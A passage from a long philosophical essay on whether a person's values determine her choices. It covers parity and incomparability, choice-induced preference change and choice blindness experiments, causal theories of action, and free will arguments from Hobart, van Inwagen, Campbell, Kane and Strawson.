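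If the graduate commits to philosophy and then turns down the law firm, she acts on her strongest reasons, and the reason she created by committing determines this later choice. But that reason cannot have determined the commitment itself, and her given reasons did not determine it either. Nozick's critics can therefore ask Chang the same question about arbitrariness. Chang can reply that a commitment is an act of will and is not supposed to be a response to a further reason. That makes the view coherent, but it also means that the graduate's values did not determine the act that settled what she values.

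Chang's evidence comes from how people deliberate. Someone who is certain that two options are exactly equal would be foolish to keep deliberating. But someone who concludes that two houses are not equal, though neither is better, usually keeps deliberating, and most people would not call her irrational. Chang suggested that this deliberation is worthwhile because it can create reasons where there were none.

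Elson doubts this explanation because people also deliberate sensibly when they believe that one option is better. While planning a trip to Texas, he found a travel insurance policy that seemed best, but he kept searching and rethinking how much cover he needed before he bought it. The extra deliberation made him more confident and reassured him that he was not wasting money. He also imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour to escape and already knows that hitting a guard with a flowerpot is better than locking him in the bathroom. The prisoner can reasonably spend the hour going over the plan.

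Conversely, people often have no reason to deliberate about options that are hard to compare. One bunch of bananas may be bigger and another slightly less bruised, but a shopper who got out a notebook and a food scale would be wasting her time. Elson concludes that whether to keep deliberating depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, not on whether reasons have run out. This considerably weakens Chang's argument from deliberation, but it doesn't show that commitments never create reasons.

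### Incomparable or only vague

Raz explained the same cases without parity. He thought that two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal. According to Elson, Raz contrasted two views of human action. On the view he called rationalism, people normally do what they believe the strongest reason supports. On the view he called the classical conception, reasons normally make several options eligible and the agent chooses one of them. Raz favoured the classical conception because he thought incomparable options were common. He argued that only desires could plausibly break so many deadlocks, and he denied that desires provide reasons. On his view, the graduate can choose philosophy by an act of will without creating any new reason for it.

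The British philosopher John Broome suggested that such comparisons are vague. Suppose the philosopher's salary stays at £40,000 while the lawyer's rises in steps of £1,000. Philosophy is clearly better when the lawyer earns £20,000, and law, let us suppose, is clearly better at £500,000. For a wide range of salaries in between, Broome held that it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it is neither true nor false that some men of middling height are tall.

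Broome argued that the whole zone is vague by considering its edges. Presumably no exact salary marks the point where law becomes better. If the options in the zone were definitely incomparable, then at a salary near that point it would be false that philosophy is better, but not quite false that law is better. Broome thought that this asymmetry is enough to make law better. The edge would then be sharp, perhaps at £93,000, which is hard to believe. The argument's weak point is the principle that such an asymmetry is enough, which several philosophers reject.

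Elson combines Broome's view with rationalism. There are several ways to make the graduate's values precise. Each ranks the two careers completely, and nothing settles which ranking is right. If she takes either career, it isn't true that she definitely ought to have taken the other. But if she takes a third job that every ranking puts last, she has definitely made a mistake. Elson thinks people may often linger over such choices simply because they are puzzled. Most people asked to point out the shortest tall man in a crowded room would likewise hesitate for some time and then pick somebody more or less arbitrarily.

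Elson aims to show that hard comparisons need not lead to radical views about agency, and his account does make Chang's special power unnecessary. But it does not support the claim that value judgements determine every choice, because he accepts that reasons will often fail to determine which of several acceptable options a person takes. He also considers whether having to choose makes people realise that they want one option more. In his own experience, this often doesn't happen. He plumps for one option and can see afterwards that the other would have fitted his wants equally well.

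So the graduate's reasons don't settle her choice if the careers are on a par, if they are incomparable, or if it is vague which is better. Her value judgements don't settle it either if one career is better but she can't tell which. A defender of the view that values determine every choice can look for some other motive that settled it, such as the wish to please her father, and in many cases there will be one. But the defender has to find that motive, for the same reason that Leibniz had to find the monk's pride.

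Finally, Elson describes a more ordinary way people could create reasons. If reasons depend on desires, as followers of Hume believe, then anyone who can change her desires can change her reasons. For example, someone might think vividly about industrial farming to strengthen her desire to eat vegan food. The method is unreliable, since she might get used to the horrors instead.

### Choosing in order to value something

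In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard examines people who try to acquire values. One of her main examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She still finds it rather dull and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, but she hopes one day to listen for the sake of the music.

A student may enrol in a music class to learn to love music. That future love can't explain why she enrols, because she does not have it yet. Her present motives include getting a good mark and seeming cultured, but if these were all she cared about, she would be content to pass the exam and keep disliking symphonies. Callard held that the student acts on a *proleptic reason*, a reason based on a value she hopes to acquire but so far only partly grasps. She would admit that she does not yet adequately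 understand why music matters, and she enrols partly to understand it better.

Callard used this to answer a dilemma about self-creation that resembles the objection to Nozick. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has created nothing new, and if they don't, her acquiring them is arbitrary. Callard replied that the aspirant's old values do not have to justify the new one, because she is trying to live up to a value that she sees imperfectly and by which she expects to judge her earlier self. Unlike Sartre's student, the aspirant does not invent anything. She can fail, and her teacher can tell her that she has missed what is good in a piece.

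A defender of the universality claim will say that the student already values becoming a person who loves music. That is true if any motive counts as a value, and it fits Frankfurt's idea of wanting to have a desire. But it doesn't follow that her stable value-system determines her choice. That system may so far contain nothing about music beyond a suspicion that she is missing something, and many people with that suspicion never enrol. Callard also thought that such changes usually happen through years of practice. A single decision, such as signing up for the class, is a small part of the process.

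### Whether choosing changes liking

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment on whether choosing something makes people like it more. He asked 225 female students to rate eight products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, on an eight-point scale. Some of them then chose one of two products to take home. Some of these women chose between products they had rated similarly, and others between products they had rated clearly differently. When the women rated everything again, they tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. The gap between the two products widened most after close choices, though by less than a point. Women in a comparison group, who were given a product instead of choosing one, did not show this change.

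Brehm took his result to support Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable after rejecting something attractive, and they relieve the discomfort by changing what they think of it. Psychologists repeated the experiment many times over the next fifty years.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the gap can widen even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman rates two posters 5 each, but ratings are imprecise, and each poster's true value to her is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she really likes more, or either one if they tie. The four equally likely cases are:

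| First poster | Second poster | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **4.5** |

If her second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen poster will rise from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one will fall from 5 to 4.5. A gap of one point appears even though she likes each poster as much as before. Her choice gave the researchers information about her liking that her first ratings did not show.

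Chen and Risen proposed a control group in which people rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices can't have changed either rating, so any widening of the gap between chosen and rejected items in this group must be an artefact. They found that the gap widened there too. Brehm's comparison with gifts does not solve the problem, because a gift is no evidence of what the recipient likes.

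In a 2021 meta-analysis, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 later studies that made this correction, with 2,191 participants in all. They estimated the remaining effect at about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be zero.

Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the artefact in another way in 2010. They told volunteers that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to read consciously, and asked them to choose one. In fact the screen showed meaningless symbols, so the volunteers' tastes could not have guided their choices. Afterwards, the volunteers learned which destination they had supposedly chosen and rated it higher than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not rise. In a later study with ordinary choices between destinations, Sharot and colleagues still found changes in ratings after two and a half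 to three years.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues misled people about what they had chosen. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. The volunteers noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

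Many volunteers then gave reasons for the choice they had not made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice *choice blindness*. In 2010 they reported a similar experiment with 180 supermarket customers who tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas. Fewer than half noticed the switch, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

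People can be led to defend even moral opinions they did not express. In 2012, Hall and colleagues asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then used a trick sheet of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements. When the volunteers read out and explained their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

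By themselves, these results cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their values. A volunteer who praises the earrings of the woman they didn't choose may like her no more than before and may only be trying to answer the question. But the experiments make it risky to infer people's values from the reasons they give for their choices, and those reasons are the kind of evidence that makes the universality claim look obvious.

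To test for a lasting change, Johansson and colleagues had volunteers choose between the same pairs of faces again. When volunteers had missed a swap, they switched to the face they had originally rejected more often than they switched in other cases. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot easily explain this, since it would favour the face that people really chose at first. A different bias is possible, because people are probably more likely to miss a swap when they hardly care which face they get, and in those cases they would often switch anyway.

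Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, reported stronger evidence in 2018. They secretly altered volunteers' answers to political questions, and the volunteers corrected only about half of the alterations. When the volunteers answered the same questions a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers, and considerably further if they had been asked to give arguments for them. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same result.

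The later experiments probably do show real changes in liking and opinion, since a change that lasts a week or appears in a new choice is more than a report revised to please an experimenter. But they fall well short of showing new values in the sense of a value-system. Someone can rate Greece above Thailand, or move along a scale about taxes, and still consider the same things worthwhile as before. Better evidence would be people giving up money or time for the supposed new value months later, in situations unlike the original one.

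These changes also differ from what Sartre and Chang had in mind. Sharot's volunteers had not chosen between destinations in any ordinary sense, and Strandberg's had marked a different answer from the one they later defended. Believing they had made the choice was enough to change their attitudes. This seems closer to what happened to Taylor's man with the cream cakes, whose desire changed when he came to describe himself differently, than to creating a value by an act of will.

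## Whether acting on values is enough for choosing

The identity claim also implies that every act an agent's values determine is a choice. Neither the smoker at the party nor the shopper with her soup is a counterexample to this implication, since neither acted on her values without choosing. But the claim has a problem even without counterexamples, because if choosing is logically the same as acting as one's values determine, it isn't obvious that values can cause choices.

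### Whether a logical link rules out a causal one

In *Free Action* (1961), the American philosopher A. I. Melden denied that motives cause actions. One of his examples was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. His argument was roughly this:

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. A motive is not logically distinct from the action it explains. (Nobody can say what the driver's intention to signal is without mentioning signalling.)
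3. So a motive does not cause the action it explains.

Melden thought that the intention explains the driver's movement by giving a fuller description of it, as signalling. A defender of the identity claim seems to already accept step 2, because she holds that values and choices are logically linked. If the argument is sound, she must stop saying that values produce choices.

Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that causation links events, whereas logic links descriptions of them. If a storm flooded a cellar, "The storm caused the flood" and "The cause of the flood caused the flood" concern the same two events, though the first is an empirical discovery and the second a truth of logic. A motive can also give us a new description of an action and still be its cause, since people often describe events by their causes, as when a doctor calls an injury a burn. Cam (1978), in *The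 Logical Connection Argument*, says that Melden and others inferred from the distinctness of cause and effect that their descriptions must be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely agree that Melden's attack failed.

Davidson's answer rescues one version of the identity claim. Let m stand for something the agent values, and suppose the defender says

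□ ∀x (Cx ↔ x is an act and, for some m, m caused x)

Here m and x are different things, so one can cause the other. As with sunburn, we still need evidence that the name applies in a particular case, since a cramp might have raised the driver's arm.

The answer does not help Edwards or Mises, who came close to treating the value and the choice as one thing, because describing one event in two ways does not make it two events. The defender can therefore say that values cause choices or that values are choices, but not both.

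### The climber's hand

Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) describes a problem for the causal version. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not choose to let go or do so intentionally.

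A defender can fairly reply that the identity claim is about acts, and that the climber's hand merely slipped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also states that he performs no action. But the defender must then say what makes a movement an act. On the causal theory, a movement is an act if the agent's motives and beliefs cause it, and the climber's motives and beliefs did cause his hand to slip. So she must add that these have to cause the movement in the right way.

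The right way is hard to specify. Davidson saw that inserting another motive doesn't help. Suppose the climber's belief and desire first made him want to loosen his hold, and this second desire made his hand shake. One can still ask how the first desire led to the second, and how the second led to the movement.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. This works well for Daniel Bennett's example of a gunman who misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman had planned to kill him with a bullet, so he did not carry out his plan. The climber's case goes wrong earlier, between his wanting to let go and his hand opening, and his reasoning may have included no steps there for events to depart from. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation.

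One proposal is that the agent's reasons must guide the movement as well as start it. Suppose the climber had believed that he could free the rope only by lifting his little finger. If he had let go deliberately, he would have lifted that finger, but a tremor would still have opened his whole hand. This test seems to distinguish the climber from a murderer. However, it is a test for intentional action, and Davidson noted that someone can do a thing intentionally without having chosen or decided to do it.

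### The voluntary and the chosen

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished choosing from acting voluntarily. On his account, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and she knows the particular circumstances. Children and other animals act voluntarily, but Aristotle denied that they choose. He also said that we call acts done on the spur of the moment voluntary but not chosen.

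Aristotle then defined choice as a "deliberate desire of things in our own power". For example, someone who wants to be healthy works out what would make her healthy, until she reaches something she can do, and then desires to do that. He argued that choice isn't appetite or anger, because other animals have those but don't choose. It isn't wishing either, because people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but can't choose either. Nor is it opinion, because opinions are true or false, while choices are good or bad.

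Suppose a father is walking beside a road when his small daughter steps off the kerb in front of a van. He grabs her hood. He would have let a shopping bag fall, so this wasn't a reflex that any falling object would have triggered. His love for her, which is central to his values, explains what he did. But he did not make a choice, because he considered no alternative and didn't wonder what to do.

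Habits provide many everyday examples of acting on values without choosing. A driver shifts to a lower gear before a bend while talking to her passenger. Some philosophers say that nothing in her mind represents the gear change, and count this against the causal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory reply that such routines run automatically in the service of the agent's goals. If they are right, the driver's wish to get home safely helps explain why she changed gear, although she never chose to. Her gear change is then a counterexample to the identity claim.

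The defender could extend the word "choice" to cover everything people do voluntarily. Her claim would then be that acting voluntarily is acting as one's values determine. That may be worth defending, but it covers a much larger class of acts, and she would be ignoring the difference between the father at the kerb and a father deciding whether his daughter is old enough to walk to school alone.

Aristotle used "choice" more narrowly than most people do. He said that a person who lacks self-control acts from appetite and not from choice, so he would deny that the smoker chose her cigarette. Weakness of will would then be no objection to the universality claim, which concerns only choices. But it would count against the other half of the identity claim, because the smoker's craving, which is a motive, would have produced a voluntary act that she did not choose. The example of the father doesn't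 depend on Aristotle's narrow sense, since even in ordinary speech it would be odd to say that he chose to grab the hood.

### Settling what to do

The father didn't think of an alternative, but thinking of one is not enough to make an act a choice. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to give up sugar in her tea. While she is still wondering, she finds that she has stirred in her usual spoonful. She had both options in mind, and her liking for sugar explains the habit, but she didn't choose to add the sugar.

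On Bratman's view, she lacked an intention. Once she intends to go without sugar, she can stop deliberating and leave it off the shopping list, which she can't do on the basis of her conflicting wants alone.

Davidson made a similar point about evaluation. Someone may judge that eating a sweet is desirable insofar as it is sweet and undesirable insofar as it is poisonous. To eat it intentionally, he must also judge unconditionally that its attractions are enough to act on. People don't always reach that judgment. Davidson also noted that someone may want a thing and know the best way to get it but fail to put the two together, like a man who wants more exercise but takes the lift every morning.

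Davidson holds that the further step is an evaluation, so a defender of the identity claim can count it among the agent's values. But she then has to explain how the man settled on one of two equally attractive bookshops without judging it better.

### Choosing before judging

In *The Act of Choice*, Holton treats the further step, choice, as an action in its own right. On his account, the agent's prior beliefs and desires do not determine the choice, though other causes may. Holton thinks that someone who has begun to wonder what to do will not usually act until she chooses, and that choosing is usually enough to make her act.

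Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes, explains why people would need such a capacity. Finding the best option is often too difficult. Suppose that a man has seen twelve flats and must give an answer tonight. Four would suit him, and he suspects that one of them is the best, but he can't work out which in time. He can judge that a flat is good enough, but so are the other three, so he still has to choose. Holton doesn't think that this reduces to picking, because the man may be using abilities that he can't describe, just as experienced firefighters and nurses often make good decisions without knowing how they do it. On Holton's view, people merely pick when they know that their process is as good as random.

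Edwards would have objected that if choosing is an act, people must first choose to choose. Holton answers that many acts involve no choice, and that acts of choosing are usually among them. The woman who stirs her tea from habit shows that the first part is true. His answer amounts to rejecting the second step of Edwards's regress argument.

Holton also claims that people often judge an option best only while or after choosing it. He cites experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people shown a row of identical objects tended to judge the one furthest to the right the best. Holton finds it more plausible that they tended to choose that object and then inferred that it must be the best than that they had a brute tendency to judge it best.

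One could reply that such people had unconscious beliefs about what was best all along. Holton accepts that some do. But judging an option best requires comparing it with the others, and he doubts that unconscious beliefs are usually connected well enough with a person's other beliefs for that. In some cases a person may have only an unconscious disposition in favour of one option. Such a disposition is still a motive in the widest sense, and a firefighter who orders his crew out of a building on a hunch presumably does so because he wants them to live. Holton's evidence therefore counts against the view that judgements of what is best determine choices, but it shows much less about whether motives do.

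The British philosopher Thomas Pink also holds that deciding is something people do. In *The Psychology of Freedom*, Pink (1996) argues that decisions have a special executive function of ensuring that the later actions they explain are rational. The driver changing gear needs no such decision, but a student who didn't decide in March where to study in September might plan the summer badly. If Holton or Pink is right, an agent's values can lead to an act with or without a choice in between.

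### The agent's own part

Velleman's 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?" describes a man who meets an old friend to clear up a small disagreement. The friend's remarks irritate him, his answers become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship in the weeks before they met, and that this resolution had made his answers sharp. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused what he said, and nothing obviously went wrong along the way, as it did for the climber. Yet Velleman thought that the man himself had not taken part in ending the friendship.

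Velleman called the general difficulty the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". People can disown any ordinary motive, so a motive can cause something without the agent doing it in the full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his solution is to look for a motive that the agent cannot disown and that can therefore play her role. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. *Responses to Critics* (Velleman 2014) gives the example of someone who sobs uncontrollably, then gets a hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. Grief causes both, but the good cry also comes from her awareness of the grief and her sense that crying is what it makes sense to do.

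Alfred Mele objected that no desire can be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thought that someone who doesn't identify with his motives still takes part in what he does, though defectively. This seems right about the man who quarrels, since his friend could reasonably blame him for what he said. But the identity claim requires him to have chosen to end the friendship, not just to have taken part in what he did, and he found out only afterwards that he was ending it.

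*Agency and Alienation* draws a more radical conclusion from Velleman's problem. It rejects the standard causal story altogether and proposes looking for the agent in the world she inhabits instead of in her mind. On that approach, the causal version of the identity claim starts from a mistaken assumption.

### Rebuilding choice from further motives

A defender can reply that everything missing from these cases is another motive or belief. The father lacked the belief that he had alternatives. The woman with the tea had not yet acted on a wish to settle the question, and Mele suggested that people generally decide with that aim. This removes an apparent puzzle about deciding, since someone who decides on Leeds cannot already have intended to decide on Leeds, but she can have intended to make up her mind. For Velleman, a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the missing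 agent. Bratman adds lasting policies about which desires to treat as reasons, and thinks that these represent the agent's own standpoint because they help to unify her life over time.

This list of motives can probably never be complete. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who argues that people can treat even their disposition to do what they ought as one more desire, stand back from it, and choose to act against their better judgement. If a motive to stand back less often were added to the list, they could stand back from that too. Watson found the same problem with Frankfurt's ranked desires. Velleman could answer that standing back to assess a motive already exercises the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Both may be right, because Wallace's agent rejects her judgement of what is *best* but can still act for a reason. The smoker, for example,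 stood back from her judgement that she ought to refuse, and smoked for the pleasure of it.

Even if the rebuilding succeeds, and every choice consists of motives and beliefs working together in a certain arrangement, it doesn't follow that whatever motives bring about is a choice. Motives can also produce an act without that arrangement. The driver, the woman with the tea and the man who quarrelled all acted from motives, but according to the rebuilt theory they did not choose, because their motives lacked something that choice requires. To save the identity claim, the defender would have to make the whole arrangement part of what it means for values to determine an act. She would then have to say that the father's values did not determine his act when he pulled his daughter out of the road.

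## What value-determined choice means for free will

The father who pulled his daughter out of the road didn't choose to, but most people would still give him credit, because what he did showed how much he cared about her. It is less clear whether he would deserve credit if his values had left him no alternative. Philosophers mostly use "free will" for whatever control over their actions people need in order to deserve praise or blame. Compatibilists think that people could have this control even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do have free will, and who therefore conclude that determinism is false. (The name has nothing to do with politics.)

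### Values and the rest of the past

Neither the universality claim nor determinism entails the other, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a random event in a girl's brain when she was twelve made her love the sea, and this love has necessitated every career choice she has made since. Her values determined all those choices, but determinism is false, because the state of the world when she was eleven did not determine her career.

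Determinism could also be true while the universality claim is false. Waller (2019) points out in *Free Will: Recent Work on Agency, Freedom, and Responsibility* that determinism concerns everything about the world at a time, not only the agent's desires and values. The past may have fixed which can of soup the shopper took, but by way of the angle of her trolley rather than her values.

So cases like the shopper's can refute the universality claim without supporting libertarianism. And a proof of determinism wouldn't show whether the smoker at the party acted on her values.

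### Whether an undetermined choice is one's own

Some compatibilists go further and argue that people are free only in so far as their characters determine what they do. Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, gave the classic argument. (Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller.) It goes roughly like this:

1. To praise or blame someone for an act is to judge the character it came from.
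2. A person's character is the sum of her tendencies to act, with their relative strengths.
3. In so far as an act is undetermined, it does not come from those tendencies.
4. So in so far as an act is undetermined, nobody can rightly praise or blame her for it.

Hobart supported the first premise with what people say when they reproach themselves, such as "How selfish!" and "How thoughtless!" He compared an undetermined choice to one a freakish demon had put into a man's mind, or to the man's legs suddenly carrying him off where he did not want to go. He did not claim that determinism is true, and he allowed that people might make small undetermined swerves, but he denied that these would make anyone freer.

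Libertarians may reply that the self stands apart from its motives and chooses between them. Hobart compared this to a story about villagers who heard their pastor explain how a steam engine works and then asked whether there was a horse inside. If an inner self makes the choice, either its preferences determine what it chooses or nothing does.

Hobart thought people often have no reason to dislike the idea that others could predict their choices, though many do. Suppose a man is alone in a room with £1,000 that belongs to someone else. If his friend says that he certainly won't take it, that is a compliment. It would be closer to an insult to say that he has free will and might do anything.

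In her 1957 paper "Free Will as Involving Determinism", the British philosopher Philippa Foot replied that when we say a man's desires determined what he did, we may mean only that he did something he wanted to do, or did it for the sake of something else he wanted. This doesn't imply that his desires were enough to guarantee the act. An undetermined choice also doesn't have to be an accident in the ordinary sense, like treading on somebody's foot. A man whose legs carried him off on their own would be astonished and would try to stop them, but a man who walks to the baker's because he wants bread knows what he is doing and would object if we held him back, whether or not his going was determined.

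Foot also denied that motives are causes, and few philosophers agreed with her after Davidson's 1963 paper. But her reply to Hobart doesn't depend on this denial, because Davidson's theory doesn't imply that motives make acts inevitable either. Suppose a woman's honesty makes it 99 per cent likely that she will hand in a wallet she has found, and she hands it in. It would be odd to say that the act did not come from her honesty. The 1 per cent chance that she would not hand it in doesn't mean that 1 per cent of the act was not hers, although Hobart's phrase "in proportion as" suggests that it does.

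The first two premises also face a problem with people who act out of character. If a generous man is mean to a waiter one evening, we can blame him for it. Hobart could say that the man had a tendency to be mean that evening. But if our only evidence for the tendency is what he did, Reid's complaint applies again. Hobart was in fact content to measure a motive's strength by its "ultimate tendency to prevail".

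### Doing what one sees no reason to do

Hobart thought that people are free when their characters determine what they do. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In the consequence argument, for which he is best known, he reasoned that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. Since none of those is up to us, he concluded, our acts would not be up to us either. In a 1989 paper, "When Is the Will Free?", he applied the same reasoning to people's values.

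Suppose that a woman could spread a lie about a colleague. She thinks it would be indefensible, she has no desire to do it, she sees nothing against keeping quiet, and she has no way to learn anything that might change her mind. Let P stand for all of this and Q for "she does not spread the lie". Let N mean "this is so, and she has no choice about it". Then

N(P)

N(P → Q)

therefore N(Q)

The first line seems plausible because people can't change on the spot what they find indefensible. The second also seems plausible, because a person in that state of mind isn't going to spread the lie, and it is hard to see how she could make that untrue. If the inference is valid, she cannot spread the lie. The argument requires only that her state of mind settles what she will do, not that determinism is true.

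Van Inwagen thought that the same reasoning applies to most of what people do. A man who is waiting for a call and has no reason to ignore the phone can't help answering it. The exceptions are conflicts between duty or long-term interest and a present desire, choices between values that are hard to compare, and ties like the one facing Buridan's ass. He concluded that people can rarely do anything other than what they do. They can still be to blame for acts they could not avoid if an earlier free choice put them in that position, as happens with a drunk driver.

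Compatibilists reply that van Inwagen has confused what the woman *will not* do with what she *cannot* do. Hobart analysed the power to do something as a kind of law, on which she can spread the lie if she would spread it were she to prefer to. A man who walks away from a light switch could still have turned on the light. For Hobart, asking whether she can spread the lie while preferring not to is like asking whether the man can turn on the light while not trying to. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson gives another example of the ordinary sense of "can", a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner. The member can't excuse himself by appealing to determinism, because his clothes are not glued on and nobody would stop him from taking them off.

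But Watson also describes someone who stays dressed because of a phobia. He too would undress if he chose to, but perhaps he cannot choose to. So Hobart's law is not enough for freedom. A better test is how a person responds to reasons. If kidnappers threatened to kill a child unless the woman spread the lie, she would presumably spread it, whereas a severe phobia might keep the man in his clothes even if they were on fire. *The Paradox of Freedom* (Kokko, 2025) uses this responsiveness as the criterion for free will. By that test, the woman is free even though her values determine what she does, and the man with the phobia is not.

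John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected in 1992 that the woman could also acquire a new motive, such as suddenly wanting to prove to herself that she can do something indefensible. Van Inwagen could answer that her state of mind would then be different, and that she had no choice about whether the idea would occur to her.

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson also showed that van Inwagen's pattern of inference is invalid. Given that nobody has a choice about truths of logic, the pattern implies that anyone who has no choice about p and no choice about q has no choice about "p and q". But suppose a man could toss a coin and doesn't. He has no choice about its not landing heads, because he can't make it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Yet he does have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, since he could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample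 and gave "no choice" a stricter meaning to avoid it, but the dispute about what the woman can do remained.

### Effort against the strongest desire

The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell also thought free choices are uncommon. In his Gifford lecture *Has the Self ‘Free Will’?*, he argued that a person is responsible for an act only if he is its sole author and could have chosen otherwise. Campbell refused to add "if he had preferred to", because people who doubt free will are asking whether the person could have preferred to.

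Campbell looked for something that heredity and upbringing do not affect. We make allowances for a man with a terrible childhood because he has to make a greater effort to behave as well as others do. If he makes as much effort as they do, we think he deserves as much praise, even if he behaves worse. Campbell concluded that people are responsible for the effort. In his view, when duty conflicts with someone's strongest desire, she can make the effort to resist the desire or withhold it, and nothing determines which she does.

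Elsewhere, Campbell accepted something close to the universality claim. He thought that where no duty is involved, people do whatever they expect to bring them what they most strongly desire, so we can usually predict what our friends will do. He thought even moral effort is predictable to some extent, because people are less likely to resist a desire when resisting takes more effort. For example, a moderate drinker who thinks he ought to refuse another glass may well refuse it, but a chronic drinker probably won't.

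This concession seems to undermine his theory. Suppose the chronic drinker makes the effort one time in ten and the moderate drinker seven times in ten. If the chronic drinker inherited his craving, then his heredity affects whether he makes the effort, so he is not its sole author.

Campbell also argued that a person's strongest desire expresses her character as it has formed so far, so her character can't influence whether she decides to oppose that desire. But her character can include both a craving for drink and a conscience that a strict grandmother instilled. If her conscience prompts her to resist the craving, one part of her character is opposing another.

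Critics told Campbell that an act which does not follow from the agent's character is mere chance. He replied that they were looking only from the outside. To someone resisting temptation, the effort seems to be her own creative act, neither necessary nor a matter of chance. That is probably how it feels, but the feeling doesn't show that the act has no sufficient cause, since people are unaware of much of what influences them. Campbell admitted that the conviction might be a delusion, though he thought determinists should explain why nobody can stop believing this while resisting temptation.

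### Torn decisions

The American philosopher Robert Kane tried to make room for undetermined choices that still come from the agent's values. In his best-known example, a businesswoman is on her way to a meeting that matters to her career when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. Her conscience tells her to stop and help, and her ambition tells her to go on. Kane's argument can be set out like this:

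1. She is trying to do the right thing, and she is also trying to get to her meeting.
2. The conflict stirs up noise in her brain, and because of it, nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed.
3. Whichever succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons that are her own.
4. People are responsible for what they succeed in doing even if they might have failed.
5. So she is responsible for what she does, whichever it is.

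Kane supported the fourth step with the example of a man who brings his arm down on his wife's glass table during an argument with her. It is undetermined whether the blow will be hard enough to break the table, but if the table breaks, he can't escape blame by saying that it might not have.

Kane called choices like the businesswoman's self-forming because they shape what a person will later value. If she stops to help this time, she may become someone who could not walk past. If she later helps without hesitation as a result, she will be acting on a character she partly made.

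The usual objection is that the outcome is a matter of luck. Suppose we rewound the world to the moment before she decides and replayed it a thousand times, and she stopped in 600 runs and went on in 400. Her values, thoughts and efforts would be the same in every run up to that moment, so nothing about her would explain why she stops in one run and goes on in another. Alfred Mele made the same point by comparing an agent with her counterpart in another possible world who has the same past but decides differently.

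Kane answered that an undetermined outcome need not be mere luck, because in every run the woman endorses what she does as what she was trying to do. But the man at the table had only one aim, and if the table had survived, he would not have deserved credit for sparing it. The woman has two incompatible aims, as if he had been trying both to break the table and to save it. Kane's example supports holding her responsible for stopping, but it gives much less support to holding her responsible for stopping *instead of* going on, which is what we would praise her for. Kokko argues more generally that indeterminism reduces a person's control over a choice insofar as it has any effect on it.

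There is also little evidence for the noise. The model that Maoz and colleagues fitted to their charity experiment had less noise when the choice mattered than when it didn't. However, none of their volunteers faced anything like the scene in the alley, and the noise in such a model could still be determined.

Even if Kane's theory is true, the agent's values determine her choice only in the sense that they give her a reason for it. They do not necessitate the choice, and they also give her a reason to choose the alternative.

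### Whether people must have made themselves

Kane needed self-forming choices partly to answer an old worry: if people's values determine what they do, it seems unfair to hold them responsible unless they are also responsible for their values. The British philosopher Galen Strawson turned this worry into an argument that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. He presents the case for a general audience in *Luck Swallows Everything*. Someone goes to buy a cake with her last £10 and sees a person collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. It seems completely up to her what to do with the money. Strawson argued that in the deepest sense it is not:

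1. She does what she does, in the situation she is in, because of the way she is.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, and she must have made this choice because of preferences she already had.
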